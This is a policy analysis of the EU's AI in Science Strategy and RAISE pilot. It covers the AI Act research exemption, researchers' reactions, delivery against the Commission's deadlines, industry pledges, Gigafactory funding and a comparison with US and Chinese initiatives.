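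A new "Scientific AI Hub" at the Joint Research Centre would monitor and evaluate AI models for strategically important research. It would work closely with the European AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the Strategy, the work "may include" studying models' capabilities and how developers evaluate them, and "possibly" developing European measures of performance and trustworthiness. The Commission gives the hub no power to demand access to a model or to delay its release. If developers cooperate, the hub could still be valuable, for example by giving a laboratory an independent comparison of two models it is choosing between.

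The strongest obligations come from Horizon Europe's ethics appraisal, which existed before the Strategy. Applicants have to identify ethical problems in their proposals, experts can review them, and the resulting requirements become part of the grant contract. These obligations apply to every RAISE project, but they don't apply to laboratories that fund their AI work from other sources, and most public research money in the EU comes from national budgets.

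### The research exemption

The AI Act is binding law, but much of AI in science falls outside it. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Another clause exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. The European Commission cites Article 2(6) in a footnote to its plans for the Joint Research Centre hub. The hub would therefore study many models that the Act does not regulate, and could only give advice about them.

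The exemption makes sense for most science. A university group that trains a model to predict battery materials shouldn't need a compliance department. The exemption's scope is less clear when members of that group found a spin-off company. It doesn't cover the company's sale of the model as a product, but the group might keep using the same model for research, publish it for anyone to download, or develop it from the start with a company in mind. In the last case, it is doubtful that research is the model's "sole purpose", and the Commission wants RAISE to encourage this kind of project. The Commission mentions "possible regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision, as a benefit for materials spin-offs.

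The uncertainty is probably only a nuisance for a battery company, since a model that suggests compounds is unlikely to count as high-risk. It matters more for a medical spin-off, because a diagnostic model can fall under the high-risk rules, and its founders may need records of data and testing that they had no duty to keep as academics. Those rules have been postponed, which gives the founders more time to prepare.

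Biological models are a harder case. The Commission warns in the Strategy that they could be misused, because a model that helps to design a medicine might also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. A research-only model could be exempt from the AI Act and still cause great harm if its developers published it without checking what it can do. Other laws, such as export controls, may apply, but the Strategy is a Communication, so its warning creates no new legal duty. The Commission could create one for the projects it funds by requiring RAISE grant recipients to assess how a model could be misused before they publish it. It already uses grant conditions to exclude organisations in China.

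## How did researchers respond, and what had been delivered by December 2026?

Researchers first reacted publicly to RAISE at the European AI in Science Summit in Copenhagen on 3–4 November 2025, where the Commission launched the pilot. Science|Business collected the Copenhagen reactions described here. Most of the speakers have a stake in research funding, and several asked for more of it. They disagreed more about whether RAISE really existed yet.

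### What is it, exactly?

After attending three sessions on RAISE, Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist and co-author of the annual State of AI report, told Science|Business, "I still have no idea what it is in concrete terms." Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association said it could still be "anything to anybody, a process rather than a structure". He wanted closer European coordination, but pointed out that some fields mostly lack data, while others lack computing power or people. That makes it hard to design one offer for all.

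Maria Cristina Russo, a Commission director, said that RAISE would give "a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw" and a humanities scholar in Rome access to large-scale AI. Kurt Deketelaere, secretary general of the League of European Research Universities, called the Strategy "quite visionary". He and Benaich could both be right, since a strategy can be visionary and still leave researchers not knowing where to apply.

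The RAISE Hub opened on 15 October 2026 as a single place to find people, data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). EGI, a federation of research computing centres, is a partner in the RAISE secretariat project. The RAISE Observatory and a discussion site called the RAISE Forum opened at the same time. As a directory, the Hub should help researchers who don't know how to get access to Europe's existing computers, but it doesn't add computing time.

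The research agenda for RAISE was also unfinished. Ten working groups of outside experts were helping to write it, and RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* lists a 16 October 2026 workshop on "shaping" the agenda.

### Is it big enough?

Benaich said that EU investments in AI are "perpetually 10-100 times too small", a range so wide that it's better read as exasperation than as an estimate. Multiplying the pilot's €107 million by those factors would give about €1 billion to €11 billion, and the upper figure is more than a tenth of Horizon Europe's seven-year budget.

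Jan Palmowski, secretary general of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities, accepted that a pilot could be small but wanted "much more ambitious funding" for the full version. Deketelaere asked for "timely and sustained" funding.

The Commission responds that RAISE will grow after 2027. The slides *AI in Science RAISE 2026* list "Not at present" as the answer to whether follow-up funding is planned for the materials network and the doctoral networks. The two statements are compatible because the EU has not yet agreed its next budget, but a university can't hire permanent staff for a network on that basis.

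### Too slow and too rigid?

Thomas Riisgaard Hansen, who runs the Digital Research Centre Denmark, said in Copenhagen that he felt a sense of speed was missing. He would have liked an "Apple keynote", with the money available "tomorrow". Science|Business reported that projects might not start until 2028–29, because most of the calls were part of the 2026–27 work programme.

Liviu Stirbat, the Commission's head of AI in science, said that in the longer term the Commission was "not really trying to chase the train now" but preparing to lead the next generation of AI. That is a reasonable position for research on new kinds of AI, but a weak answer to a materials scientist who wants to use today's models.

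The estimate of 2028–29 now looks too pessimistic for at least part of the pilot. Applications for the two thematic networks closed on 21 April 2026, according to HaDEA (2025), the EU agency that manages the call. Horizon Europe normally allows eight months between a deadline and a signed grant, so these networks should start work in early 2027. The materials automation projects should follow around the end of 2027, and one might hope for results by 2028–29.

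Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said that Horizon Europe projects running in 2025 had fixed their plans before ChatGPT launched and had little room to change them. Zaharieva accepted the criticism and said she wanted to reform the programme so that scientists could change direction mid-project.

This would make it harder for the funder, which chose the project for its original plan, to check what it was getting. But in a field that moves this fast, finishing an obsolete plan is probably the bigger waste. Such a reform seems most likely to come with Horizon Europe's successor in 2028, too late for the teams the pilot funds.

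### One laboratory or many?

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that published the blueprint for a CERN for AI, had objected to a purely distributed design during the 2025 consultation. Its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argues that manufacturers and drug companies won't adopt AI tools unless they can trust them to be very reliable, but by the think tank's figures the AI industry spends only about 2% of its research budget on safety. The response argues that a public institute could fill the gap.

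The think tank argues that such an institute needs a physical centre. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all made their breakthroughs by putting large computers and excellent researchers in the same place, and DeepSeek, the Chinese company known for its efficiency, also needed very expensive infrastructure. General-purpose models increasingly beat specialised ones, so if Europe builds one model per sector, they could all be overtaken.

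The think tank therefore proposed a hybrid institute. A central hub with its own staff and computers would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI, and programme directors would fund teams across Europe for limited periods with clear milestones. The institute would be legally independent of the Commission so that it could pay competitive salaries. It would spend heavily on trustworthiness at first and move towards applications later.

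I find the evidence for concentration little more than suggestive, because the companies also had far more money than any European laboratory.

Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost of the blueprint at €30–35 billion over the first three years, roughly 300 times the €107 million RAISE pilot. A central hub with the pilot's budget would be one more medium-sized laboratory.

A distributed institute is the sensible choice on that budget. It uses buildings and salaries that national governments already pay for, and it leaves good researchers at the universities that need them. But most members have another employer and other duties, and the institute can't outbid American companies for staff. It will also struggle to train a very large model. Security is harder too. The think tank points out that a single site can restrict access to research that others could misuse, which would help with the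 biological models that worry the Commission.

The Commission adopted the think tank's idea of pursuing both better AI and better science with AI. For trustworthy AI, though, RAISE has a working group of 15 experts who discuss transparency, legal questions and reproducibility, rather than a laboratory that builds trustworthy models.

### What scientists trust AI to do

Some of the doubts in Copenhagen were about AI itself. Mikkel Leihardt, head of the Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science, expected AI to help detect cancer but warned that its fabricated output could distort science and damage public trust. Christina Egelund, the Danish science minister, said that AI "cannot and should not replace scientific curiosity".

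A survey by the publisher Elsevier, released during the summit, suggests that many researchers share these doubts but use AI anyway. Of more than 3,000 researchers worldwide, 58% had used an AI tool for work, up from 37% a year earlier. But 39% called AI unreliable and only 22% called it trustworthy. Respondents liked that it saved them time, for example by finding and summarising papers, but a slight majority said they would not use it to come up with hypotheses or design experiments.

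Elsevier sells AI tools to researchers, so it has an interest in the subject, though the low trust figures don't favour its products. The survey raises two difficulties for the Strategy. Use of AI was growing quickly before RAISE had funded anything, so scientists may need better tools more than encouragement. And the Commission's €32 million for automated laboratories pays for systems in which AI chooses the next experiment, while a slight majority of respondents said they wouldn't use AI for a similar task. If those projects publish their failures as well as their successes, the results could show whether this reluctance is justified.

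### Delivery against the Commission's own dates

The annex to the Strategy gives a date for most of its actions, which makes it possible to compare the plan with the record.

| Action | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the RAISE pilot | Q4 2025 | Launched 3 November 2025 |
| Start initial coordination | Q4 2025 | Kick-off meeting 13 January 2026 |
| Set up the academic advisory board | Q4 2025 | Applications closed 4 September 2026 |
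| Fund thematic networks | Q4 2025 | Applications closed 21 April 2026 |
| Fund doctoral networks | Q4 2025 | Application deadline 24 November 2026 |
| Fund laboratory automation | Q4 2025 | Food call open until 2 February 2027 |
| Secure access to AI Gigafactories | Q4 2025 | Gigafactory plan stalled |
| Campaign for private pledges | 2026 | Launched 15 October 2026 |

The Commission did best on commitments that required only an announcement. Whether it met the dates for funding depends on whether "fund" means allocating money or awarding it. It adopted the main work programme in December 2025, so it allocated the money in time, but applicants had to wait for the calls to open and then for the results.

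According to the European Science Foundation's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026), the foundation leads the 13-organisation consortium behind SCIANCE, the coordination project, and will host the RAISE secretariat. The consortium is starting with five areas: physics and astronomy, materials, life sciences, earth sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. Besides the research agenda, it is to produce a plan for upgrading research infrastructure. ERCIM News reports that the secretariat should continue after the project ends in 2028. The next EU budget begins that same year, so a delay in agreeing it could leave the secretariat without money just when RAISE is supposed to grow.

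The advisory board more clearly missed its deadline. The Commission invited applications only on 15 June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026), more than five months after the board was due to exist. Global Young Academy's *The European Commission is looking for AI experts* describes a group of 10 to 15 academics who will give independent advice. It's unclear whether the Commission had appointed them by early December. Even if it had, the pilot's main calls were already written, so the board will mostly influence what comes after them.

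It is also unclear whether the Commission had signed the first network grants. The materials call funds only one network. No RAISE doctoral student can have started yet. After the ordinary competition, the Commission will shortlist proposals worth about three times the available budget, according to CORDIS's *RAISE Doctoral Networks for AI in Science (RAISE pilot)*. In 2027, roughly €90 million of proposals will therefore compete for €30 million.

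### The Dublin pledges

At the second AI in Science Summit, held in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission presented its revised guidelines on generative AI and asked companies and foundations to contribute to RAISE. The first to pledge were Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributions can include AI models, computing capacity, software licences, data, training, fellowships or money. Donors must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the scheme every year.

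The Commission had warned in the Strategy about growing industry influence and "vendor lock-in", meaning over-dependence on proprietary models from private and foreign companies. Whether the pledges make this worse depends on what a laboratory still has when a pledge ends. It can spend a cash grant with any supplier, and it can keep a dataset or model it has downloaded. But after two years of free access to a model on a company's own servers, the laboratory's software and its students' habits may depend on that model, and the company can start charging.

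In-kind pledges will therefore probably ease the current shortage of resources but later make laboratories more dependent on the donors, unless the Commission insists on terms that let laboratories move their work elsewhere. An annual review can show whether a company kept its promise, but it doesn't give laboratories that freedom. The risk differs between donors. Nvidia's chips already power several of Europe's public supercomputers, so its pledge adds to an existing dependence.

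Mistral, a French AI company, also announced a partnership with CERN to develop what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics. CERN, which had served as a metaphor in this debate for two years, is now a participant. The partnership avoids dependence on a foreign company but still involves dependence on a private one. CERN is better placed to negotiate than most institutions because it has data and engineers that Mistral needs. A small university that accepts free model access has much less to bargain with.

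### Gigafactories and the next EU budget

RAISE's largest promise, up to €600 million worth of access to AI Gigafactories, depends on sites that don't exist yet. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for up to seven of them. EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) values the call at €30 billion.

By November, however, the plan had still made little progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, attributes this to a dispute between member states over how much the 2028–34 budget should spend on competitiveness. EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first AI summit, with funding, red tape and safety on the agenda. The two outsiders invited to brief them were Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, which had just pledged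 resources to RAISE.

The budget dispute also affects RAISE's expansion after the pilot, which the same budget has to fund. Scientists can use the smaller AI Factories in the meantime. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so the Commission has about a year left to commit the €600 million under that programme.

### Do the US and China have a strategy?

In Copenhagen, Russo said the aim was to outpace the United States and China, which were strong in AI but lacked "a strategy and dedicated actions" on AI in science. The European Commission's Strategy contradicts her, stating that the US, China, Japan and the UK "have launched national AI in science initiatives". For China, it cites a March 2023 news report about a science ministry programme covering mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy.

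Russo had a better case on the United States, because the Commission's reference there is a 2024 White House report, which is closer to advice than to a programme. That case no longer held three weeks later, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, on 24 November 2025. The order told the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use it to train scientific foundation models and run automated experiments, much as the Commission hopes to do through RAISE. The department had 270 days to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem. It owns its laboratories and computers, whereas the Commission has to persuade national governments and universities to share theirs.
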